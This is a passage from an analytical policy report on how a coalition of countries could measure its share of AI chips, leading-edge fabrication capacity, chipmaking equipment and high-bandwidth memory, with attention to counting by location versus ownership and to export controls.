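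King's figure shows what is possible and doesn't measure actual rentals. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how much compute China uses without seeing into cloud companies' operations, and recommends requiring these companies to identify their customers.

Chinese companies' use of AI chips outside China is well established. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Each B200 has a little over twice the computing power of an H100, so the contract covers about 34,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

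A coalition that includes the United States could withhold rented chips from China more easily than chips inside China, because American cloud companies could close the accounts if the US government ordered them to. The coalition should therefore count rented chips as its own when estimating how much computing it could deny to others. But until it acts, Chinese developers can train on those chips, and many of the contracts in Southeast Asia run for five to seven years.

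### Chips in storage

Some chips have left the factory but aren't running anywhere. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

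An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's data, so the stored chips equal more than half of the computing capacity that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025. The chips are geographically in China, but customs statistics list them under a separate territory, and a count of running chips leaves them out. A coalition that classifies them as outside China should allow for the possibility that a decision in Beijing could quickly change that.

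Changes in US export rules can also change the figures quickly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule issued in January 2026 could permit exports of up to one million chips to China. If all one million arrived and were H200s, they would roughly double China's legal stock as of December 2025.

### What frontier developers use

Only part of the installed stock is relevant to training the largest models. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of ordinary businesses, and Meta and Google use many of theirs to rank posts and adverts. The 60 or so sites on Epoch AI's list hold about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, according to Liang. Even these sites are not used only by frontier developers.

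The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 12 million H100-equivalents is 27% of the world total, that total was about 44 million in July 2026, but growth from the end-2025 stock suggests 30 to 35 million. The 12 million may include capacity that was still under construction. Either way, a coalition that inspected every site on the list would leave most of the world's AI chips uninspected.

Governments can reach frontier developers' compute more directly through the companies that own it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. All five suppliers are American, so the US government could reach both developers' hardware through them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate attempt to estimate how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and inference. A coalition that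 cares only about frontier AI would find shares of that smaller total more useful than shares of all installed chips.

### Which host states count

Any country with a large AI data centre has some share of the stock by location. Many of these countries lose most of that share when analysts count by ownership instead. Their combined effect on coverage is also limited. Based on the customs figures, if every country except China joined the United States, coverage by location would rise from 72% to about 90%.

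Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are the clearest examples of countries hosting AI computing with foreign owners and customers. The Carnegie Endowment reports that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across the three. American companies will own most of the chips in these data centres, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity.

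EU members' combined share, already below 5% by location in the MUFG chart, presumably also shrinks when compute is counted by owner, because American companies run many of Europe's large data centres. Japan, by contrast, keeps the chips in the Tencent deal when compute is counted by owner, because they belong to a Japanese provider, though their user is Chinese.

The US government has authorised exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, according to the Middle East Institute. Both are local companies, so their chips count for the Gulf by both location and ownership. Chips in American-owned data centres in the same countries would count for the Gulf only by location.

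The United States still has some influence over the chips at G42 and HUMAIN, because it made the exports conditional on security and reporting requirements. The Middle East Institute calls the conditions vague and wants the government to publish them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the United States could stop these companies from using the chips they have or could only block further sales. The unpublished conditions are therefore not a sound basis for counting the Gulf's chips toward the US total.

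### How quickly a share goes out of date

The stock's average growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 includes a surge in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold that year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, a coalition that started with every chip but received no new ones would hold about 38% of the stock after a year, compared with 30% at the average rate since 2022.

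Old shares often remain in use. The MUFG chart dates from February 2026 and is labelled "2025-26", but its 75% for the United States and 15% for China match the catalogue from May 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly doubled between those dates. The chart also uses the word "controls" for the United States' 75% of frontier compute, although the catalogue figures are based on where the clusters are located.

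Estimates of growth also depend on the measure. The H100-equivalent reflects only how fast a chip does arithmetic. Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Countries with mostly older chips probably have a smaller share of the capacity to run agents than their share of H100-equivalents suggests. China's position is harder to judge, because its H20 chips are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory.

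The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that a stockpile can lose much of its importance within a year. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added about 3 percentage points to China's share at the end of 2025. They would add about 1.5 points to its share of the current world stock, which has probably passed 40 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, roughly as much as China's entire stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

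## Leading-edge chip fabrication capacity

If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, factories have yet to make about 85% of the compute that will exist in two years. A coalition therefore needs to know who runs those factories. The United States hosts a quarter of the world's advanced fabrication capacity by one reasonable count and at most a tenth by another.

### Counting wafers

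Fabs use wafers of different diameters, so the OECD converts their wafer starts per month to 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has (12 ÷ 8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a fab that starts 100,000 12-inch wafers a month has a capacity of 225,000 8-inch equivalents. Epoch AI and most of the trade press count 12-inch wafers instead, so their figures for the same fab are less than half as large.

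Much of the underlying data comes from commercial databases, whose providers fill gaps with informed guesses. The OECD considers these guesses too indirect to support confidence intervals and thinks the Chinese figures are probably too low because Chinese fabs disclose little.

Three choices affect the ranking more than these errors do: how advanced a process must be to count, whether to include companies that make only their own chips, and whether to credit a factory to the state it is in or to its owner's home state.

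### The node cutoff

The OECD defines advanced logic as processors, as opposed to memory, made at nodes below 20 nanometres. In September 2025, Taiwan had the capacity to start 1.55 million advanced logic wafers a month, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million, all in 8-inch equivalents. South Korea had about as much capacity as China. The OECD also counts 48 fabs able to make advanced logic, with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, which implies a world total of about 3.5 million and a US share of about 24%.

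Much of that capacity could not make a current Nvidia chip, because leading accelerators use 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs produced about 1.1 million 12-inch wafers at those nodes in the last quarter of 2025. That is roughly 0.8 million 8-inch equivalents a month, less than a quarter of the OECD's total for advanced logic. Epoch AI also estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below. Almost all of that TSMC capacity is in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are made there.

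The research firm TrendForce used cutoffs between these two. In its 2023 figures, reported in Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, Taiwan had 68% of capacity for processes of 16/14 nanometres and better, the United States 12%, South Korea 11% and China 8%. Taiwan had nearly 80% for processes that use EUV lithography, which TrendForce says began with the 7-nanometre generation.

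| Cutoff | Fabs included | Date | Taiwan | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 nm | All | September 2025 | 45% | 55%, including 24% for the United States |
| 16/14 nm and better | Foundries only | 2023 | 68% | 32%, including 12% for the United States |
| EUV processes | Foundries only | 2023 | Nearly 80% | Just over 20% |
| 5 nm and below | All | 2025–26 | About 90% | About 10% |

A cutoff can also be too narrow. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, two quarters before TSMC's first was due. For a few months, a count of 2-nanometre products on sale would have left out TSMC, which makes almost every AI chip.

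Five nanometres is the right cutoff today for a coalition that wants to build frontier chips, but a coalition that wants to stop others needs a cutoff that includes older processes, because outsiders can make slower accelerators on older equipment. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to work without EUV machines, but China's 0.39 million wafer starts still equal about 170,000 12-inch wafers a month. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 33,000 a month for their 2025 accelerators, based on Epoch AI's estimate that they used 12% of advanced wafers.

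China thus has about five times as many wafers as the four American designers used, yet Huawei's expected output of AI compute in 2026 is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Older processes give less computing power per wafer, other products use the same production lines, and Huawei is short of memory. A wafer count with a cutoff wide enough to include older processes can show that China has room to expand, but it greatly overstates how much AI compute China can make now.

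### Companies that make their own chips

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips for others to design. Intel has traditionally manufactured chips it designed itself, although it and Samsung now also sell foundry services. The OECD's total includes both kinds of factory, while TrendForce's includes only foundries. This is probably the main reason the American share is 24% in the OECD's figures and 12% in TrendForce's, though the dates and cutoffs also differ a little.

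The same choice affects estimates of TSMC's dominance. DRAMeXchange reports that TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $40.2 billion against $3.26 billion for second-placed Samsung. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share for the year to be 44%, using a market definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips. Both figures cover revenue from all nodes, so neither measures TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity.

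Whether a coalition should count Intel's fabs depends on the time horizon. Nvidia couldn't move Rubin production to Intel within a month, because engineers design a chip for a particular process and then have to qualify it on the new line. A switch over several years is more realistic. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) report that Samsung has won orders for Tesla's AI chips and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. They expect the shortage at TSMC to push more customers towards Samsung and Intel.

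The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) describes an August 2025 agreement to turn federal funding into a 9.9% stake in Intel, which would make the US government Intel's largest shareholder. The stake gives the government influence over Intel but doesn't guarantee Intel customers. Intel has postponed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030 and has warned that it might cancel the project if it can't find more buyers. A coalition should probably exclude Intel's own-use capacity from an estimate for next year and include it in one for the 2030s.

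### TSMC in Arizona

The fabs at TSMC's site in Phoenix are at very different stages, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*:

| Fab | Process | Latest reported stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building complete; equipment due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
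| Third | 2 nm and a successor | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not announced | Site preparation (July 2026) | No public date |
| Fifth | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |

Only the first fab at TSMC's American campus counts toward today's coverage. TSMC says the whole campus will eventually produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Every 10,000 12-inch wafers made there each month would equal about 3% of world output at 3 to 5 nanometres in late 2025. That 3% goes to the American share if capacity is counted by location, or to Taiwan's if it is counted by company headquarters.

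The capacity located in a country could come to differ greatly from the capacity its companies own. TrendForce forecast, according to Evertiq, that the United States would host 17% of the world's advanced foundry capacity by 2027, and that TSMC and Samsung would account for more than half of that U.S. share. This would leave American companies with less than 8.5% of the world total.

As host, the US government can inspect the Phoenix fabs, block their exports or shut them down. Expanding them without TSMC's help would be harder. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first fab because it couldn't find enough workers able to install the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Local building unions opposed its plan to bring in specialists from Taiwan, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. If relations between Washington and Taipei broke down, the first fab could probably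 keep running for a while, but the unfinished ones would be hard to complete. Arizona's capacity is therefore safer to count as American in a denial test than in a self-sufficiency test.

Investment totals are a poor measure of leading-edge fabrication capacity. GeekRadar reports that President Trump put TSMC's Arizona investment at $365 billion at the December ceremony, but the company told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) says the money will pay for 12 facilities, which include packaging plants as well as fabs.

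### Forecasts for 2030

The United States has the largest planned increase in advanced logic capacity, at 0.62 million wafer starts a month, followed by Taiwan with 0.47 million, according to the OECD. Planned increases in the next four economies total 0.52 million. If companies built all the planned capacity and nothing else changed, the American share at nodes below 20 nanometres would rise from 24% to about 29%, and Taiwan's would fall from 45% to about 40%. But the OECD counts every officially announced fab, including some where construction may not start for five years or more.

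In December 2025, TrendForce forecast that the United States would have 28% of advanced-node capacity by 2030 and Taiwan 55%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). TSMC expanded its Arizona plans in July 2026, but the extra fabs probably won't add much capacity by 2030, because even the third Arizona fab is due only by the end of the decade.

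The forecast looks somewhat optimistic given how American projects have gone. Samsung planned to start production in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, then postponed it to 2025. TSMC first scheduled its second Arizona fab for 2026, then delayed it to 2028. Strong demand from American customers has since led the company to move the date up to the second half of 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Even on that schedule, volume production will start nearly five years after the fab was announced.

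Other well-known percentages measure different things. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, expect the American share of fab capacity of every kind to grow from 10% to 14% by 2032, and the United States to attract 28% of capital spending on fabs between 2024 and 2032. The Trump administration aims for domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. According to the Stimson Center, the Arizona site will need time before it can supply a substantial part of that demand.

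### From wafers to AI chips

Wafer starts don't account for yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, so a coalition whose fabs have poor yields has less useful capacity than its share of wafer starts suggests. This doesn't seem to be a problem in Arizona, where yields at TSMC's first fab are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*.

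The number of chips per wafer also depends on the design. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if TSMC used a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers intended for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000, for AI instead, it could make roughly 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7s, if enough memory and packaging were available. Those TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, around twice China's entire stock at the end of 2025. A small leak of advanced wafers could therefore matter a great deal, because TSMC can process 109,000 wafers in about three weeks, based on the 3-nanometre capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 a month given in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026).

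Until recently, AI used only a small part of leading-edge capacity. In 2025, 12% went to the four big American designers, slightly more than the 10% of world capacity outside TSMC. In principle, Samsung and Intel could have supplied nearly all those wafers if the designs had suited their processes. So a coalition holding 90% of leading-edge capacity would not necessarily have left outsiders short of AI chips.

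That slack is disappearing. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI systems, so they aren't directly comparable with the 12%, but they still indicate a sharp change. TSMC has run short of cleanroom space and can't fully meet demand for about two years, so a customer who wants more wafers will have to take them from another customer.

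Advanced packaging can limit chip production more than wafer supply does. According to Epoch AI, this happened in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 90,000–110,000 by the end of 2026.

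Analysts disagree about how much this has helped. Chiam and colleagues think the packaging shortage is easing and that wafers have become the main constraint. TrendForce expects the severe packaging shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Both may be right if packaging remains scarce but wafers run out first. The OECD, whose database leaves packaging out, acknowledges that assessments based only on wafer fabrication are becoming less complete as packaging matters more.

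Packaging also weakens the case for counting Arizona's output as American. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant there only in 2026, and Amkor has moved the start of production at its Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028. Until these plants open, most AI accelerators with Arizona-made dies will probably need to be packaged in Taiwan. The main American alternative is Intel's EMIB packaging, which Google and Amazon are adopting to different degrees for their accelerators.

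## Chipmaking equipment market share

Fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Shanghai buy most of their machines from the same few companies. Three of the five largest are American, one is Dutch and one is Japanese, so those three countries' governments have a lot of influence over who can build advanced fabs. The Netherlands accounts for only about a fifth of the world's equipment sales, but it supplies every EUV machine. A coalition without the Netherlands could account for most equipment sales and still be unable to equip a leading-edge fab.

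### What the machines do

A fab builds a chip one layer at a time, repeating much the same steps for each. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the cycle. Deposition tools lay a thin film of material on the wafer. Coating tools, also called tracks, cover the film with photoresist, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. After the fab develops the pattern, etching tools cut it into the film, and stripping tools remove the leftover resist. Polishing tools flatten the surface between layers, and inspection tools look for defects and misaligned patterns. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

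Most layers don't need EUV light, so fabs print them with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use longer wavelengths. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer detail.

### Each country's share of sales

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the 2025 market at $136.2 billion and ASML's revenue at $27.5 billion, or 20%. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA complete the top five.

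ASML reported revenue of €32.7 billion for the year, about $37 billion at the average exchange rate. Excluding the €8.2 billion from servicing and upgrades leaves about $27.6 billion, so TechInsights appears to count only machine sales. Dividing ASML's full revenue by TechInsights' market total would give 27%, but that would include services in ASML's revenue and not in the market total.

The definition of the market matters less. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) covers only the tools that process wafers and puts their market at $129 billion, which would raise ASML's share to 21%.

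Counting by buyer gives a different ranking. SEMI, the industry's trade association, reports that chipmakers in China bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, about 37% of the world total, while those in Taiwan bought $31.5 billion, those in South Korea $25.8 billion, and those in Europe only $2.9 billion. Purchases show where fabs are expanding, but a coalition needs the sellers' shares to judge whether it could stop that expansion.

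CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has calculated these for 2024 from TechInsights' data. A dash means that it gives no figure.

| Tool type | United States | Japan | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | At most 4% | 17% | 79% | Near zero |
| Deposition | 61% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Dry etching | 59% | 29% | At most 1% | 11% |
| Polishing | 60% | – | – | Almost 11% (2023) |
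| Tools for advanced packaging | 65% | 15% | – | 7% |

CSET doesn't add these up into national totals, but a rough estimate is possible. Lithography makes up about a quarter of the market, judging by ASML's revenue and the Dutch share of that segment. If American companies sell about 60% of everything else, they have roughly 45% of the whole market. Dutch companies have a little over 20%, counting deposition tools as well as lithography. Chinese companies had 6.5% in 2025, according to the industry analyst Castellano (*China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*). That leaves about a quarter for Japan and everyone else. The American figure may be a little high, since Japanese companies lead in coating and wet cleaning.

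These shares assign each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes the underlying dataset, warns that this is a poor guide to where production happens. The rule can also change which countries lead a segment. Mattson Technology makes its tools in the United States, but CSET counts it as Chinese because Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state-backed investor, bought it in 2016. Largely because of this classification, China ties with Japan as the top supplier of dry stripping tools, at 35% each.

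Counting by location adds Germany to the list. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) finds from 2022 trade data that Germany stands out as a net exporter of chipmaking equipment, alongside the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

### Tools that only one country supplies

A fab can't replace a missing lithography machine with extra etching tools, so equipment behaves like several stages of production, each of which can limit output. The United States and Japan together might have 70% of equipment sales, but they could not equip a fab for chips at 5 nanometres or below using only what their own companies make.

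Many lesser-known tools also come almost entirely from one country. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* lists them using data from about 2021. The table combines those figures with CSET's newer figure for physical vapour deposition, a way of coating wafers with metal.

| Tool | Main supplier | Share | What a buyer could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands | 100% | Immersion DUV machines, with more steps per layer |
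| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands | 91% | Nikon's machines (Japan, 9%) |
| Advanced resist coating | Japan | 96% | Less advanced tools from Germany, China or South Korea |
| Physical vapour deposition | United States | 86% | Tools from NAURA (China, 10%) |
| Laser lithography without masks | Sweden | 97% | Electron-beam tools, mostly Japanese |
| Wafer bonding | Austria | 83% | Tools from SUSS MicroTec (Germany, 13%) |
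| Wafer handling | Japan | 88% | Tools from the US, South Korea, Taiwan, France or China |

How indispensable a country is depends on how good the next-best tool is and how long a buyer would have to wait for a proper replacement, not on market share alone. Japan's 88% share of wafer handling gives it little power, because the machines are fairly simple and companies in at least five other countries already make them. Sweden's 97% share matters little for mass production, because its tools draw patterns too slowly.

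By that test, EUV gives its supplier the strongest position in the industry. A fab without EUV can print a fine pattern in several passes with immersion machines, as SMIC does. Castellano estimates that a 7-nanometre fab starting 50,000 wafers a month would normally use 15 DUV machines and 5 EUV machines, and that a Chinese fab would use 20 DUV machines instead. The extra passes also require more etching and deposition. But ASML also makes nearly all the immersion machines, and Nikon makes the rest. If the Netherlands and Japan acted together, they could withhold both kinds of machine.

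EUV machines would also take the longest to replace. ASML introduced its main EUV line in 2013 and shipped the first machine for high-volume production in 2018. A more precise version took almost ten years and reached its full specification in 2025, even though ASML already had the engineers, suppliers and customers that a newcomer would lack. At past rates of progress, a rival starting now would probably need more than a decade.

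Replacement can be much faster for simpler tools. China's share of the polishing market rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it from one company, Hwatsing. Advanced coating tools probably fall in between. Even after a rival builds a working machine, qualifying it at a leading-edge fab takes two to four years, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned online guide.

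### Parts suppliers

ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and some of them are as hard to replace as ASML itself. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany makes all of its lenses and mirrors, according to longform.social, a blog that analyses ASML's annual report. The Machine Behind AI says that Trumpf, another German company, is the only source of ASML's lasers, and that the Swiss company VAT supplies 75% of the vacuum valves that deposition and etching tools need. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that it bought in 2013.

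At this level, Germany is essential to EUV, although it sells almost no lithography machines. The United States also has direct leverage, because it could block Cymer's exports from San Diego. Cymer's work counts as Dutch by headquarters and American by location, but only location matters for an export ban.

Even China has some influence over the supply of parts. In 2025 it restricted exports of certain rare earths used in the magnets in ASML's machines, and extended the rules to foreign products containing them. It then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade agreement with the United States. ASML had been preparing for such restrictions since early 2024 and saw no material effect on its customers.

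The number of these states a coalition needs depends on its goal. A coalition that only wants to deny EUV machines to outsiders needs just the Netherlands, because Zeiss's mirrors are of little use to anyone who can't build the rest of the machine. To be sure of its own supply, it also needs Germany, the United States, and a source of magnets that China can't cut off.

### Installed machines and servicing

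Each year's equipment sales add to a stock of machines that last for decades. About 95% of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a model from the early 1990s, are still running, and ASML intends to support them until at least 2035.

New machines also take time to affect chip supply. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, it takes more than a year after a lithography machine is delivered for chips from a new production line to reach shops. A coalition that stopped all equipment sales today would barely reduce the supply of chips before 2028.

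Chinese chipmakers bought almost $100 billion of equipment in 2024 and 2025 combined, and Castellano thinks they were hoarding it because they feared further sanctions. Those machines would keep working after an embargo, so a coalition's share of current equipment sales overstates how much it could limit Chinese chip production in the next few years.

Servicing offers a way to influence existing fabs. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and engineers who know them, and ASML sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. Its latest standard EUV model processes 37% more wafers an hour than the previous one, and ASML has been upgrading customers' existing machines to the same specification. Service and upgrade sales grew by 26% in 2025, twice as fast as machine sales. In its accounts, ASML attributes this partly to the growing number of installed machines.

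A coalition should estimate its share of servicing separately, because a servicing ban would gradually reduce output from existing fabs, which a ban on new machines can't do. Fabs could delay the effect by using stored parts, taking parts from idle machines, or hiring independent repairers, and simpler machines would probably last longer than complicated ones. For lithography, a coalition's share of servicing is probably close to its share of all the machines ever sold, because the original manufacturer has the designs and the spare parts.

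### The foreign direct product rule

American companies sell at most 4% of lithography machines, but the US government claims the power to decide who may buy almost any of them. Its foreign direct product rule lets it assert jurisdiction over a product made anywhere in the world if the maker used American technology, software or equipment (CNAS 2026). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the rule covers everything from ASML's lithography machines to Tokyo Electron's etching tools. A company that ignored the rule could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of access to American technology.

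The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would use the rule to force allies to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to do so. If they didn't make enough progress, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American rules to their companies, although a national security waiver could extend the talks. The bill singles out fabs run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of its sponsors.

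The bill is close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban.

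The Dutch foreign ministry has called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Netherlands already restricts many of the same machines. It has never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, and it has required licences for some DUV machines since 2023. The dispute is mostly about who decides what ASML can export and about its remaining sales to China, which provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025.

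The strongest US penalty, cutting ASML off from American technology, would also hurt the United States, so fines are a more believable threat. Without that technology, ASML might be unable to build EUV machines for anyone, including Intel and TSMC's fabs in Arizona.

A coalition that includes the United States but not the Netherlands or Japan can therefore partly count Dutch and Japanese tools in a denial test. It should not count them in a self-sufficiency test, because the rule only restricts sales and can't make ASML build machines.

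### Chinese toolmakers

Export controls also create customers for Chinese toolmakers. TechInsights reports that these companies have benefited as foreign suppliers reduced their presence in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that further limits would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in saying so, but the sales data fit his argument.

According to CSET, Chinese companies' share of the world market for deposition tools rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024, and their share of etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% to almost 9%. Castellano puts their share of all wafer fab equipment at 1.2% in 2021, 5.6% in 2024 and 6.5% in 2025. CSET's figures are more reliable. Castellano's total of $41.4 billion for the world market can't be right, because he gives $27.6 billion for ASML alone. His percentages are still plausible, since they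 fall between China's near-zero share of lithography and its 7% to 11% share of several other segments.

Chinese companies have gained less market share in the most demanding tools. They have less than 1% of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time. In lithography, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has reached only 4% of sales of i-line machines, an old type that fabs use for less advanced chips. If a coalition cut off all foreign tools, Chinese fabs could probably replace many of their polishing, etching and deposition machines within a few years, but they would have to rely on the lithography machines they already own.

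Sales data could miss a breakthrough, though. CSET's dataset excludes tools that a conglomerate develops only for its own use, so if Huawei built a working EUV machine for its own fabs, China's share of the lithography market would still be close to zero.

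## High-bandwidth memory output

Chinese fabs can keep making AI processors with the lithography machines they already own, but each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China makes very little of it. Two South Korean companies sell more than four-fifths of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron sells nearly all the rest. Micron makes its HBM outside the United States, so the American share is 18% when counted by company headquarters and close to zero when counted by where the memory is made.

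### Why AI chips need it

Processors have improved faster than memory, a mismatch that ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* calls the memory wall. It slows AI chips most when a language model is writing its answer, because the processor must reread the model's weights for each new word or part of a word. Nvidia's Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, so it can read all 288 gigabytes of its memory about 76 times a second. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM, reads 1.6 terabytes a second, so it can read its 128 gigabytes only 12.5 times a second, however fast it does arithmetic.

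A chip without HBM still has some uses, such as processing a user's prompt, which takes more arithmetic per byte of memory than generating the answer does. Huawei designed the 950PR for prompt processing.

### How companies make and count HBM

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. A memory fab makes DRAM dies, cuts tiny vertical holes through them and fills the holes with copper to carry signals and power. After thinning the dies, the manufacturer stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. A 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 contains 12 memory dies of 3 gigabytes each.

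The base die in an HBM stack handles logic rather than storage, so HBM production also depends on logic fabs. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4-nanometre process, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

TrendForce tracks several measures of supply in its *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), and other analysts add wafers and stacks:

| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
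|---|---|---|
| Wafers | DRAM wafers that fabs start for HBM | Ignores yield |
| Stacking capacity | Wafers a company could prepare for stacking | Some capacity may be idle |
| Stacks | Finished HBM units | Stacks differ in size and speed |
| Bits or gigabytes | Total storage | Ignores speed |
| Revenue | Sales in dollars | Changes with prices |

Wafer counts overstate China's memory output relative to South Korea's because China's yields are lower. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20% to 30% of the HBM3E (the generation before HBM4) that the Chinese company CXMT makes is usable, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs nearly three wafers to produce as much usable memory as SK hynix gets from one.

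Counting stacks can also mislead, because stacks differ in capacity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect, but each held only 16 gigabytes. Their combined capacity equals that of fewer than 6 million of the stacks used in a Rubin.

### South Korea's share

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives each company's share of HBM revenue. The South Korea column adds the shares of SK hynix and Samsung.

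| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | South Korea | Micron (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | **79%** | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | **79%** | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | **79%** | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | **79%** | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | **83%** | 18% |

The figures for the latest quarter add up to 101% because of rounding, so South Korea's true share is nearer 82%.

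SK hynix's share fell by 14 percentage points in a year and Samsung's more than doubled, but South Korea's share hardly changed because Samsung gained most of what SK hynix lost. A coalition that includes South Korea can therefore mostly ignore shifts between the two companies. Such shifts would matter much more if the companies had headquarters in different countries, or if a coalition had an agreement with SK hynix but not with the South Korean government.

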